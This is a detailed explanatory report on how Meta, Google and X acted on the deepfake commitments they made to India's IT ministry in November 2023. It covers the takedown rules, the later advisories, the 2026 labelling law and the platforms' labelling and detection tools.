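# Did platforms keep their November 2023 deepfake undertakings to India's IT ministry?

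## What the platforms agreed to in November 2023

On 23 and 24 November 2023, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which oversees online platforms, met Meta, Google and other technology companies to discuss deepfakes. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. After each meeting, a minister told reporters what the companies had agreed to do. The companies do not appear to have published their own list of these undertakings, so almost everything known about them comes from the government or from unnamed attendees.

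The immediate cause was a deepfake of the film actress Rashmika Mandanna that went viral early that month. The actor Amitabh Bachchan drew attention to it and called for regulation, according to Asia News Network's *New regulation to tackle deepfake soon, platforms to be held accountable* (2023). Fakes of other well-known people, including the actress Kajol, also circulated. Prime Minister Narendra Modi publicly warned about the technology on 17 November, Swarajya later reported.

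MeitY had already sent the larger social media companies an advisory on 7 November, a letter telling them how it expected them to apply the existing rules. They were to make reasonable efforts to identify deepfakes and to remove them within 36 hours of a report, according to the ministry's release, which Odisha News Times' *Union Government issues advisory to social media intermediaries to identify misinformation* (2023) reprinted. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the deputy IT minister, called it the second such advisory in six months. Some companies replied by describing what they were already doing. The government thought they should do more, The Tribune reported on 21 November, and it summoned them.

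### The law already in force

Indian law calls a service that carries or hosts other people's content an intermediary. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) shields intermediaries from liability for what their users post, a protection called safe harbour. To keep it, a platform has to follow the IT Rules, which MeitY issued in 2021 and amended in October 2022 and April 2023. MeitY explained in an answer to parliament, *Protection Against Deepfake Video Crimes* (2023), that under Rule 7 a platform that fails to follow the rules loses safe harbour and becomes punishable under any law that applies. Losing safe harbour does not itself impose a fine, since somebody still has to sue or prosecute the platform.

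In November 2023, Rule 3(1)(b) of MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021) listed eleven categories of content that users must not post, including obscenity, content harmful to children, computer viruses and unverified online games. Item (v), on misinformation, and item (vi), on impersonation, cover deepfakes without using the word. MeitY relied on both in *Complaints of Deepfake Technique* (2023), another parliamentary answer. Chandrasekhar spoke of twelve prohibited categories at the time, but his ministry later counted eleven in *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), which matches the text of the rule.

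Press reports from those weeks give the time limit for removing a deepfake sometimes as 24 hours and sometimes as 36. The IT Rules contain both limits and a third that the reports mostly leave out, and which one applies depends on who complains.

| What starts the clock | Time limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a notice from the government | 36 hours | 3(1)(d) |
| A complaint by the person shown, or someone acting for them, about impersonation, nudity or a sexual act | 24 hours | 3(2)(b) |
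| Any other user's request to remove misinformation or impersonation | 72 hours | 3(2)(a) |

Platforms therefore have 72 hours to act when a stranger reports a fake video of an actress, but 24 hours when the actress reports it herself. Much of the confusion came from the ministry. In the 7 November release, Chandrasekhar gave platforms 36 hours from a report by "either a user or government authority". By 24 November, the figure in the same sentence had become 24 hours in *Centre gives 7-day deadline to social media platforms to address deepfakes*, an agency report carried by The Morung Express. Neither version matches the rule. MeitY's February 2024 answer applied both 36 hours and 24 hours to a complaint by the impersonated person. Any test of the platforms' speed has to use the limits in the table.

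### The meeting of 23 November

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, chaired the first meeting. The nearest thing to a text of the agreement is the statement MeitY issued that day, which Governance Now's *Deepfake* (2023) reproduced. According to the ministry, the government, academics, social media companies and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, agreed to work together and to identify "actionable items" within ten days. The items were to cover four subjects:

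- detection of deepfakes both before and after a user posts them
- prevention, meaning an effective mechanism to stop them spreading
- reporting, with quick handling of complaints
- awareness among the general public

Taken literally, this was an agreement to draw up a list of tasks. The ten days ended on 3 December, and a further meeting in the first week of December was to settle the plan. MeitY set no date by which any platform had to detect or block anything. *The Statesman*, in a report carried by Asia News Network, described the outcome even more weakly, presenting the four subjects as issues the participants had discussed, including whether platforms could stop people posting deepfakes at all.

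Vaishnaw's later remarks fit the weaker reading. In an interview six days after the meeting, summarised in Storyboard18's *Deepfakes pose a big threat to democracy and social institutions* (2023), he called the platforms "fully willing to cooperate" and said the December meeting would take up the steps they were willing to take on their own, so those steps were evidently still undecided. The same article reports that companies were given a few days at the meeting to take deepfakes down or lose safe harbour, but MeitY's statement contains no such ultimatum. The statement also does not include the standard operating procedure that, according to The Tribune, the government had planned to hand over.

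The minister went further on detection when speaking than the ministry did in writing. According to Outlook Business' *IT Ministry To Draft Regulations On Deepfakes*, a reporter asked how regulation would work on encrypted services such as WhatsApp. Vaishnaw answered that the professors in the room no longer considered deepfakes difficult to detect, and that all the platforms had agreed detection was possible within existing privacy frameworks. If he reported their position correctly, the companies could no longer use a lack of technology as an excuse. Agreeing that detection was possible did not commit them to scanning private messages, though, and he mentioned no standard of accuracy.

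He also told reporters that the companies understood the need for much heavier regulation, Storyboard18 reported that day. The government would write the new rules itself and said it would begin at once. It wanted ideas from the platforms, including on how to deal with apps that produce deepfake videos.

### The meeting of 24 November

Chandrasekhar held the second meeting, titled "Digital India Dialogue with intermediaries", the next day. He told the press that the platforms had agreed to align their terms of use with Rule 3(1)(b) within seven days, by 1 December, which was the most definite undertaking of the two days. Lokmat Times' *Platforms must align terms of use with 12 area prohibited* (2023) reported his remarks at length. He also said that the companies accepted that the existing Act and rules already obliged them to deal with deepfakes, and that MeitY would appoint an officer and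 expect 100 per cent compliance.

Two people who declined to be named because the meeting was private gave Reuters a less friendly account of it. In Business Recorder's version of the report, Chandrasekhar complained that many companies had not updated their terms despite rules dating from 2022. He told them to remind users of the prohibitions, either at every login or by sending out reminders, and threatened to order it if they did not. One source recalled him calling this "non-negotiable". According to Reuters, the ministry claimed in a press statement that all platforms had agreed to align their guidelines with the rules, but neither Reuters nor the ministers reported that the companies had accepted the login reminders. The reminders therefore count as a government demand, which MeitY put in writing in an advisory that December.

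The seven-day undertaking did not add much to the law. The bans that Reuters attributed to 2022, on obscenity, content harmful to children and impersonation, were all in the original rules of February 2021. Before October 2022, a platform's user agreement had to tell people not to post such content. An amendment that month also required the platform to make reasonable efforts to cause users not to post it, and in April 2023 MeitY added that the platform must make such efforts "by itself" as well. A company that promised in November 2023 to align its terms was mostly promising to do what the law had required of it for more than a year.

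The footnotes that MeitY attached to the amended rules show that the 2021 wording expressly required the user agreement to warn against each category on the list. The 2022 wording dropped that requirement. A platform must inform users of its terms and make reasonable efforts to keep the listed content off, but no clause plainly obliges it to copy the list into the terms. MeitY still read the rule the old way in its answer of 8 December, which described a duty to have the user agreement warn against impersonation and cited the item number that ban had carried before the amendment. A company lawyer could have argued that the amended rule imposed no such duty, so the undertaking did add a date and a commitment to terms that match the list entry by entry.

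### Who attended, and who confirmed it

The ministry claimed that "all platforms" agreed, but which companies that covers depends on who attended, and MeitY's statement on the first meeting named none. Navjeevan Express (2023), a small news outlet, listed Facebook, X, WhatsApp, Telegram, Snapchat and the Indian microblogging service Koo as attending on 23 November. Larger outlets mentioned only social media companies, makers of AI tools, NASSCOM and professors. X therefore probably attended the first meeting, but the evidence comes from a single minor source.

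The fullest list of attendees at the 24 November meeting, published by Swarajya a month later, includes Meta, Google, Telegram, Koo, the Indian social network ShareChat, Apple, HP and Dell, "among others". X may have been one of the others, but there is no firm evidence that it attended the meeting, where, according to Chandrasekhar, the platforms accepted the seven-day deadline. It is therefore doubtful that X is bound by the undertaking, though it is bound by the IT Rules like everyone else.

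Only Google confirmed taking part. Its spokesperson thanked the government for the chance to meet "jointly with industry stakeholders" and discuss safeguards around synthetic content, according to Business Today's *Will help Indian government towards developing responsible AI* (2023). The company committed to further collaboration and to sharing its expertise. After the second meeting, it told Reuters in general terms that it had robust policies for removing harmful content, while Facebook did not respond, according to Dawn's *India asks social media giants to deter deepfakes* (2023).

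On 29 November, with both deadlines still running, Browning (2023) published a longer statement for Google, *Our approach to protecting users from the risks of AI generated media*. She referred to a "multi-stakeholder discussion" with the Indian government and set out Google's own plans for labels and watermarks, but she did not mention the seven-day or ten-day deadline or say that Google had agreed to any of the plans in Delhi. Meta and X seem not to have confirmed the terms. The wording of every undertaking therefore comes from the government. This does not show that the ministers misreported the meetings, since a company has little reason to advertise a promise that a regulator can hold against it.

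### Whether labelling was part of the deal

Labelling is the hardest item to classify. Vaishnaw told reporters on 23 November that deepfakes had to carry labels and watermarks (signals embedded in a file that mark it as AI-made), though these alone would not solve the problem. *India's Plan To Tackle Deepfake* (Rizwan, 2023), an article for the fact-checking site BOOM, quotes him as saying, "All the social media platforms agreed on it."

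The "it" in Vaishnaw's remark could mean that the platforms agreed to label, or only that they agreed labelling was necessary. The second reading is safer, because none of the four subjects in MeitY's written statement includes labelling, and Chandrasekhar's account of the following day concerned terms of use. Vaishnaw's remark is good evidence that the participants discussed labelling and that, by his account, no platform objected, but it is weak evidence that the platforms promised to do it. Labels became a legal duty only in February 2026, under the amended rules that DW described.

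### The undertakings

The list below gives each undertaking in testable form. Items 2 to 5 come from the four subjects in the ministry's statement of 23 November. The companies agreed only to identify steps on these subjects, so a platform that did too little on one of them fell short of an aim it had accepted but did not miss a deadline. Neither the ministry nor the companies set any tests, so the ones here are inferences from the ministers' words.

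1. Identify action items on detection, prevention, reporting and awareness, jointly with the government, academics and NASSCOM. The deadline was ten days, or 3 December 2023. A list of concrete steps on all four subjects by that date would count as keeping it. Because the task was joint, a missing list would not be the platforms' failure alone.
2. Detect deepfakes before and after users post them. There was no deadline. A platform keeps this if it checks uploads as well as material already online, and if outsiders who post or look for deepfakes find that the checks usually work.
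3. Prevent deepfakes from spreading. There was no deadline. The test is whether a fake that the platform already knows about stops circulating, copies included.
4. Provide effective and quick reporting. The improvement had no deadline, but the legal limits of 24 and 72 hours already applied to complaints. Keeping it means that a victim can find the reporting tool easily and gets a result within those limits.
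5. Raise public awareness of deepfakes. There was no deadline and no stated amount. Almost any sustained campaign aimed at Indian users would satisfy it, which makes it the easiest to keep.
6. Align terms of use with Rule 3(1)(b). The deadline was seven days, or 1 December 2023. Terms in force for Indian users by that date and covering all eleven prohibited categories, misinformation and impersonation among them, would count as keeping it.
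7. Label or watermark AI-made content. This was at most an agreement in principle, which Vaishnaw reported and the ministry's statement omitted, and it had no deadline. A platform acts in keeping with it if viewers in India see a label on realistic AI-made content, including content made with another company's tools.

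## What the government's own record shows

The platforms' seven days to align their terms of use ran out on 1 December 2023. On 5 December, Chandrasekhar met them again to review progress and wrote afterwards on X that many were responding. Unnamed officials told the Press Trust of India news agency that some platforms had complied and that the government had given "slow" ones more time, according to Rediff's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules*.

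According to the officials, some platforms had only partly aligned their terms, with gaps on misinformation, impersonation and content harmful to children, among other things. Platforms with gaps on misinformation and impersonation had missed the deadline on the issue that led to the meetings. The officials also said that in many cases users could not easily find the community guidelines or the list of prohibited content. Storyboard18's sources added that only some companies had begun to warn users against posting deepfakes. The officials named no company and gave no count, so outsiders could not check these claims. Neither report mentions the list of action items that was due on 3 December.

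The slower companies got another seven days. A final meeting was to follow, and the ministry would then decide whether it needed new rules or only advisories. That meeting seems not to have taken place, at least not in the same form, because the ministry still counted only two of these dialogues on 26 December, as did Chandrasekhar in mid-January.

### The advisory of 26 December 2023

Chandrasekhar had promised an advisory within two days of the review. It came three weeks later, and he described it as incorporating the "agreed to" procedures, as reported by Mishra, in *MeitY issues advisory to curb deepfakes & misinformation on social media*. The ministry did not share the full text, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms*. Its main contents are known from a press release, which Vikaspedia's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries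 to comply with existing IT rules* (2023) reproduced, and from a list in MeitY's *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024), an answer to the lower house of parliament. Platforms had to:

- tell users what Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits when they register, at every login and whenever they upload or share something
- warn users about the criminal penalties, and state in their terms that platforms must report legal violations to the police
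- identify and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes
- let users and victims report violations easily, including from inside the app
- obey the Grievance Appellate Committee, a government body that hears appeals against platforms' decisions on complaints
- do more to keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps

In November, the login reminders were only a government demand. If the minister's phrase "agreed to" was accurate, the companies had accepted them by late December. But no company seems to have confirmed this, and the item on loan and betting apps has no obvious connection with the deepfake meetings, so the phrase probably does not describe the whole document.

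A month after Vaishnaw said that all the platforms had agreed on labelling, his ministry issued a document meant to record agreed procedures, but none of the directions the ministry reported to parliament concerned labels or watermarks. The list of directions was not exhaustive, but an undertaking to label every deepfake would have been odd to leave out. The omission is further reason to think the platforms had agreed only that labels were desirable.

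Chandrasekhar said that MeitY would watch compliance "in the coming weeks" and amend the rules if necessary. On 16 January 2024, the day after the retired cricketer Sachin Tendulkar complained about a deepfake of himself, Chandrasekhar told reporters that compliance had been "mixed" and that amended rules would follow within a week, Deccan Herald reported. He also said that day that the government was ready to block a platform that took deepfakes casually. Storyboard18's *Indian government contemplates stricter regulations to combat deepfake threat* (2024) summarises an interview at Davos in which Vaishnaw also said that the ministry was preparing an amendment. No amendment followed in 2024.

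The ministry's last overall judgement on the November 2023 commitments appears to be "mixed". A minister said this on the record, and it fits what the unnamed officials had said in December. But he was arguing for stricter rules, and he did not say which platforms had failed or at what.

### What legal force an advisory has

Chandrasekhar acknowledged the limits of his advisory at a separate press conference on 16 January, which Deccan Herald also covered. He said the rules already banned misinformation and deepfakes but did not require the specific changes to terms of use: "That prescription is not there in the rules". He wanted to amend the rules so that platforms would have to make those changes.

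Three weeks later MeitY gave parliament a different account, claiming that a platform that failed to observe the advisory would breach the IT Rules and "automatically" lose safe harbour. This cannot be right for the parts of the advisory that went beyond the rules. Safe harbour depends on the Act and the rules made under it, so ignoring the advisory matters legally only where the advisory repeats an existing duty, such as removing an impersonation after the victim complains. A platform that did not show the list of prohibited content at every login disregarded the advisory but broke no rule.

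### The two advisories of March 2024

*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) describes MeitY's next advisory, issued on 1 March 2024 in response to a controversial answer about Prime Minister Modi from Google's chatbot Gemini. The advisory told platforms to get the ministry's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

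On 15 March, just as those reports were due, MeitY replaced the advisory and dropped the permission requirement. The law firm JSA compares the two versions in its briefing *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024). The ministry does not appear to have published any of the reports.

Both versions contained a clause on marking AI-made content. Under the first version, quoted by Lokmat Times, a platform whose software lets people create or alter text, audio or video that could serve as a deepfake should label the result or embed "permanent unique metadata or identifier" in it. The second kept this choice and, according to LatestLY, added that if a user then changes the content, the metadata should identify the user or computer that made the change.

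This was the first advisory in which the ministry asked platforms for labelling, and the request was much weaker than Vaishnaw's remark in November. A platform could choose metadata, which viewers don't see when scrolling through a feed. The clause also applied only to content made with the platform's own tools, so Meta had nothing to label under this advisory if someone made a fake video with another company's software and uploaded it to Facebook.

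MeitY sent it to eight recipients, which Business Today (2024) listed as Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google and YouTube, Twitter (by then renamed X), Snap, Microsoft and LinkedIn, and ShareChat. The same eight had received the December advisory, so X had the ministry's demands in writing from that month, whether or not it attended in November.

In the 15 March text, MeitY also came closest to making a written finding against the industry. It observed that IT firms and platforms were "often negligent" in their duties under the IT Rules, Udayavani (2024) reported. As in December and January, the ministry did not say which ones.

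### What MeitY told parliament and the Delhi High Court

Ministers' answers to parliament, though more formal than remarks to reporters, contain almost no information on compliance. The answer of 7 February 2024 lists the directions in the advisory and the duties in the rules, but it names no non-compliant platform and gives no figures. In its 9 February answer to the upper house, MeitY claimed to be "regularly monitoring" compliance with the rules and the advisory but did not report what it had found. Chandrasekhar signed both answers less than a month after telling the press that compliance was mixed.

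In fairness, the members of parliament had asked MeitY about its strategy and policies, not about which companies were failing. But MeitY had been asked in an earlier question for details of any complaints the government had received about deepfakes, and it opened its reply with a statement of its policy aims.

The government gave the Delhi High Court a fuller account of its own activity. Chaitanya Rohilla, a lawyer, and Rajat Sharma, a journalist who runs the channel India TV, had petitioned the court over the lack of regulation. The court's order in *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024) reproduces the main part of the status report that MeitY filed on 21 November 2024. That part describes two research projects on detecting fakes, one of which had produced a prototype called FakeCheck that some police agencies were testing. It also describes three committees, including one on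 deepfakes that MeitY had set up on 20 November, the day before the hearing and almost exactly a year after the meetings in Delhi. It does not mention the undertakings, the advisories or whether any platform had complied.

The judges agreed with the petitioners that delay was causing hardship. They gave the government a week to name the committee's members, several of whom it had identified only by office. They told the committee to hear from platforms and victims, and wanted its report within three months if possible.

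MeitY also told the court that it had no power to monitor online content on its own initiative, according to Deccan Herald. This is hard to reconcile with the "regular monitoring" it had promised parliament, unless the ministry meant that it checked companies' policies and paperwork rather than posts. If so, it could check whether a platform's terms listed impersonation, but it relied on complaints and reports from others to learn of deepfakes that were still online. The official record is therefore a reasonable source on terms of use but a poor one on detection and removal, and the fact that it names no offender is weak evidence that the platforms complied.

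### From promised rules to binding ones

The government missed its deadlines by much more than the platforms missed theirs. In November 2023 Vaishnaw said the next meeting, in early December, would discuss what to put in the draft regulation, according to Free Press Journal's *'Deepfakes Have Emerged As New Threat To Democracy'*. At the end of December there was no draft. In January 2024 Chandrasekhar promised an amendment within a week, but it took more than two years.

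MeitY's draft rules, published on 22 October 2025, proposed that a label cover at least 10 per cent of an image or video, or fill the first 10 per cent of an audio clip. The ministry issued the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They dropped the 10 per cent figure but kept the duty to label. They also define "synthetically generated information", the legal category for realistic AI-made or AI-altered content, for the first time in Indian law. According to ThePrint's *'Message has gone home'* (2026), platforms must label such content and preserve its provenance metadata, the data in a file that records how it was made. The largest social media platforms must also ask users before they publish whether their content is synthetic, and check the answer with an automated process.

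Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told parliament on 6 August 2026 that platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content once notified, and two hours, down from 24, to handle complaints about things like nudity or impersonation (IANS, *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*, 2026). An ordinary user's report does not start the three-hour limit, just as it did not start the 36-hour one, but an actress who reports a fake of herself is entitled to a result within two hours.

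Some press reports in August 2026 wrongly described these measures as proposals, but the rules had applied since 20 February. MeitY had a further draft amendment open for comment in April 2026, but Prasada's description in August matches the February rules. There is no sign that the later draft had come into force by early December.

The amendment turned several loose undertakings into duties. Checking users' declarations is a form of detection before posting, and labelling no longer depends on how one reads Vaishnaw's remark. The new rules do not prove that the voluntary approach failed, even though Chandrasekhar had said that he would legislate if compliance was incomplete. AI tools changed a great deal in the two years before the rules, and Vaishnaw had announced new regulation before any platform had had time to break a promise. The new limits also cannot be used to judge what platforms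 did before 20 February 2026.

Google and Meta told the ministry at a meeting that they doubted they could comply with the rules, particularly the three-hour limit, according to ThePrint's *Govt refuses to dilute AI content rules* (2026). The meeting lasted about half an hour. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, repeated that the government would not reconsider and left after about 20 minutes.

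At a more relaxed meeting on 12 March, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Snapchat, ShareChat and others discussed deepfakes and bots with the ministry, which presented no draft and made no formal request, according to ThePrint's *'Thinking-aloud exercise'* (2026). Officials asked what platforms were already doing and whether AI systems should need people's consent before imitating them. They were also considering a minimum standard for every platform. The two sides were still exploring what it might contain, more than two years after the companies had agreed to identify action items on detection and prevention.

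### The August 2026 talks with Meta

Meta's next confrontation with the ministry began when Facebook briefly restricted a video that Modi had posted on 23 July. Meta attributed the error to its automated filters. The government summoned the company's executives, and Vaishnaw and Krishnan met a team led by Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, on 5 and 6 August. Technical discussions followed on 7 August.

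The officials' questions concerned matters central to the 2023 undertakings. According to NDTV's *On Day 3 Of Talks, Meta Tells Centre How It Plans To*, they asked why harmful AI-made content kept reappearing and spreading after being flagged, and why unlabelled AI-made videos remained visible although the rules now required labels. Outlook Business (2026) reported a further complaint that Meta's algorithms kept recommending synthetic content after it had been flagged. The officials wanted people to review sensitive cases, so that the system would catch fakes of public figures without mistaking their genuine posts for fakes.

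The two sides gave different accounts of Meta's reply. Government sources said that the company had admitted "serious issues" and had said it was working hard on the problems and had solutions it could deploy. According to ETV Bharat's *Mark Zuckerberg Apologises For CSAM And Deepfake Content* (2026), the sources also said that Meta's chief executive had apologised for deepfakes and child sexual abuse material on its platforms. Kaplan's written statement was much narrower. As quoted in Sharma's *After PM Modi post row, Meta faces tough questions on algorithms, deepfakes* (2026), he apologised for "the error restricting PM Modi's post" and mentioned no failure over deepfakes.

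The alleged admission needs some caution because it comes from anonymous officials in the middle of a dispute over a post by their own prime minister, and Meta has not confirmed it. But the complaints about unlabelled and resurfacing videos are specific, and ThePrint's sources gave a plausible account of Meta saying that its systems were not fully equipped for the volume of unlawful content and that it could not control all of it. Meta could have said this without conceding that it had broken a promise.

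Officials also threatened Meta's safe harbour on a new ground, arguing that a company whose algorithms choose who sees what is no longer a neutral intermediary. The government was examining the point and consulting other platforms about their status, according to Telangana Today's *Govt asks Meta to act against deepfakes, harmful AI content* (2026). The government does not seem to have announced a decision.

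Business Today's *Indian govt, Meta to hold another round of talks this week* (2026) reported that the talks would give an early sign of whether Meta had acted. On 18 August, ministry sources told ThePrint that they had seen "some action" on child sexual abuse material. They reported no comparable progress on deepfakes and said only that platforms must label AI-made content.

### The October advisories and the objections to fast removal

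On 8 October, as protesters in Delhi demanded the resignation of the head of the Election Commission, MeitY again asked large platforms to label synthetic content, especially content presented as showing current events, and to prioritise complaints from government bodies, according to Business Standard's *Govt asks social media firms to act on unlawful content linked* (2026). Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026) reported that the ministry also asked for user-awareness campaigns. Labels had been compulsory for almost eight months, so the reminder suggests that officials still found too many videos without them, though the advisory, as reported, gave no numbers.

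A separate advisory on 10 October went to Meta alone. It asked the company to review its recommendation systems so that they did not disproportionately amplify manipulated or misleading content or show users only "a single or limited set of narratives", according to Free Press Journal's *Centre Asks Meta To Review Instagram, Facebook Algorithms To Curb Misleading Content* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Centre asks Meta to review content recommendation system* (2026) reported that MeitY wanted a report on the measures taken and that digital-rights advocates warned of censorship. The request about narratives has little to do with deepfakes. A platform might resist it for good reasons, and that resistance would not show whether the platform had kept its undertakings.

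Critics of fast removal have a similar worry about the rules themselves. Platforms have only three hours to decide whether a notice is lawful, and they risk losing their safe harbour if they refuse it but face no comparable risk if they remove a lawful post. This imbalance predates the three-hour limit. In December 2025 Meta restricted two AI-made videos of Modi posted by Congress, the main opposition party, after notices from the Delhi police. Meta said the videos did not break its own standards but that ignoring the notices could endanger its legal protection, according to Digital Watch's *Meta restricts Congress AI videos in India*. *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026), by the digital-rights group SFLC.in, documents takedowns of posts about the October protests.

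Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India between January and June 2026, up from 28,000 in the same months of 2025, according to Surya and Usmani in *Blocked, never told why*. The government says that most takedowns of the past two years concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children, while SFLC.in found that most of those following a protest in May 2026 were political. Neither description counts deepfakes separately, so the increase does not show that Meta had become better at removing them. Some users never learned who had asked for the restriction. On 2 December, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported a new MeitY advisory asking platforms to share government takedown notices, along with the alleged violation, with the people affected. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A of the IT Act,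 which the government issues separately.

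## What Meta, Google and X said and changed

### Terms of use and reminders

Undertaking 6, to align terms of use with Rule 3(1)(b) by 1 December 2023, is the easiest to check because it had a deadline and terms of use are public. None of the three companies appears to have announced a change to its Indian terms that week. Browning published Google's statement two days before the deadline. She cited "long-standing policies" that already applied to AI-made content and described new YouTube measures due "in the coming months".

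A company whose terms already covered all eleven prohibited categories did not need to change them. EU DisinfoLab (2023), an organisation that studies disinformation, compared five platforms' policies in a factsheet dated 30 November, the day before the deadline. Only Facebook and TikTok mentioned AI directly in their rules against disinformation, while X and TikTok referred to "synthetic media". The other three platforms were not in breach for leaving AI out, since Rule 3(1)(b) does not mention it either. The comparison covered only AI and disinformation, so it does not show that any platform had fully aligned its terms with the rule.

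X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) is dated April 2023, so the company apparently did not rewrite it for the deadline. X acts under this policy only if someone has deceptively altered or shared the media and it is likely to cause widespread public confusion, affect public safety or cause serious harm. The Indian rule bans impersonation regardless of its likely effects. A convincing but harmless fake of an actress praising a film could therefore break the Indian rule but not X's deepfake policy, though X may cover some of these cases elsewhere in its terms.

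The companies do not seem to have announced the login reminders the ministry wanted either. At the review on 5 December, officials told platforms that all eleven categories also matched offences in the Indian Penal Code, according to The Arunachal Times' *Govt meets companies over deepfake issue*. YouTube came closest to such a reminder in March 2024, when it began requiring uploaders to declare realistic AI-made material. This requirement reaches people at upload, one of the moments MeitY's December advisory specified, but does not tell them what Indian law prohibits.

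### How AI labels work and where they fail

After 2023, the companies worked mostly on labels. The uploader can tell a platform that a video is AI-made, or the platform can detect this by reading data inside the file or analysing the picture and sound.

The simplest method is to have the uploader tick a box, after which the platform adds a label. This works for honest creators, but someone faking a politician to mislead voters has good reason not to tick it. According to *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, YouTube may penalise creators who "consistently" fail to disclose. That would do little to deter someone who opens an account to post a single fake.

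Provenance metadata does not depend on the uploader's honesty, as long as the software that made the file adds it and nobody removes it. The best-known standard is C2PA, also called Content Credentials. A camera, editor or AI tool attaches a record of how it made or changed the file, and the platform reads the record and adds a label. Weatherbed (2026), in *Instagram and X have an impossible deepfake detection deadline*, explained why this often fails. Open-source AI models and "nudify" apps may never attach the record, the record is easy to remove, and some platforms accidentally strip it during upload. India's 2026 rules require permanent metadata but do not mention C2PA or any other open standard. Tech Policy Press warned that each platform would have to build its own scheme, and that other platforms could not use the resulting data.

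The remaining method is automatic detection, in which software looks for signs of AI in the content itself. It is the only one of these methods that can catch a dishonest uploader who has removed the metadata, but it misses some AI content and flags some real content. Browning reported that a Google classifier could identify audio from Google's own AudioLM model as synthetic with nearly 99 per cent accuracy. That figure does not measure how well Google would detect a voice cloned with another company's software.

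YouTube also lets creators remove many of its automatic labels by answering "No" to the question about AI. They cannot do so if the video contains C2PA metadata, if they made it with YouTube's own tools, if a human reviewer applied the label or if YouTube is highly confident that the content is AI-made. Otherwise, a creator who has lied about using AI can apparently remove the label by giving the same false answer again.

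### Google and YouTube

Google's Indian statement repeated a disclosure rule that YouTube had already announced worldwide on 14 November 2023, nine days before the first Delhi meeting, in *Our approach to responsible AI innovation*. YouTube launched the disclosure tool on 18 March 2024, according to *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* (2024). Creators now have to declare content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened. They don't have to declare cartoons, beauty filters or colour correction.

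This was a real step on labelling (undertaking 7), although a label could at first sit in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. In May 2026 YouTube moved the label for realistic content to just below the player on long videos and onto the picture on Shorts, its short vertical videos. In *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), YouTube also announced that it would start labelling realistic AI-made videos automatically when creators had not said whether they used AI. That partly addresses detection (undertaking 2) but does little to stop deepfakes spreading (undertaking 3), because a label alone does not change how YouTube recommends a video.

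On reporting (undertaking 4), Browning promised that people could request the removal of AI-made content that imitates their face or voice through YouTube's privacy process, and YouTube has since allowed such requests. It still decides each one on its own criteria, including whether the video is parody or satire, while the Indian rule on complaints by an impersonated person has no express exception for parody. YouTube says on its help page for these requests that it will email people the outcome, but not how soon.

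Google's most ambitious change is likeness detection, which searches new YouTube uploads for the faces of people who have enrolled. YouTube's *Empowering Creativity and Connection through AI* (2025), a post on Google's India blog, announced on 17 November 2025 that the tool was rolling out to everyone in the YouTube Partner Program, through which creators earn money. YouTube extended it to selected officials, political candidates and journalists in March 2026, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026), and later to all eligible adult creators, PPC Land reported.

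To get this protection, a person must own or manage a YouTube channel and give Google a government identity document and a video of their face. The system then scans each new upload once and shows the person possible matches, some of which may be genuine footage. According to YouTube, it matches faces but not voices, is still experimental and is unavailable in some countries. The enrolled person has to review the matches and ask for removal, so a fake can stay up until they notice it. Of the three companies' measures, this comes closest to systematic detection of deepfakes of particular people. It reached Indian creators about two years after the Delhi meetings.

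### Meta

Meta's first substantial measure for India was a public helpline. In February 2024 it announced a WhatsApp service with the Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers whose Deepfakes Analysis Unit would run it (Meta, *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline*, 2024). The service opened on 25 March in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu (Eastern Mirror, *MCA, Meta partner to launch WhatsApp tipline to detect deepfakes in India*, 2024). Anyone could forward an audio note or video and receive an assessment of whether AI had produced any of it. Raina (2024), who heads the unit, described it as a unique resource in India.

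The helpline is Meta's clearest step to raise awareness (undertaking 5), and it came within weeks of a general election. It is less useful for reporting (undertaking 4). A person who sends a video to the unit learns whether it is fake, but sending it does not count as a complaint to Facebook or Instagram and does not start a legal time limit for removal.

In May 2024, Meta began adding labels when users declared AI content or when its systems found standard industry signals in a file. The reason was unconnected with India. A Facebook user had edited a clip of US President Joe Biden to make him seem to touch his granddaughter inappropriately, and Meta left it up because its policy covered only alterations made with AI. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, agreed that the clip broke no rule but recommended labelling misleading media more widely, as Meta's *Labeling AI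 Content* (2025) recounts.

The original label read "Made with AI" and later became "AI info". Instagram required users to declare realistic video and audio but not images, though it still labelled images when it detected a signal. Meta later moved some labels from the post itself to a menu that viewers have to open. Under the policy it described in early 2026, this applies to posts whose metadata shows that AI modified them but did not create them. This is a serious weakness for deepfakes, because many are real videos with a swapped face or voice. If the uploader does not declare the fake, it may appear without a visible label even when its metadata is intact.

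Over 29 days in October 2024, users saw Meta's labels on more than 360 million items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. On Facebook, Meta counted over 380 billion label views but only about 26 million actions, such as clicking to learn more, or roughly one action for every 15,000 views. These figures are worldwide, with no breakdown for India, and cover all labelled content, not just deepfakes. They also leave out AI-made posts that Meta failed to label, so they don't measure what share it caught.

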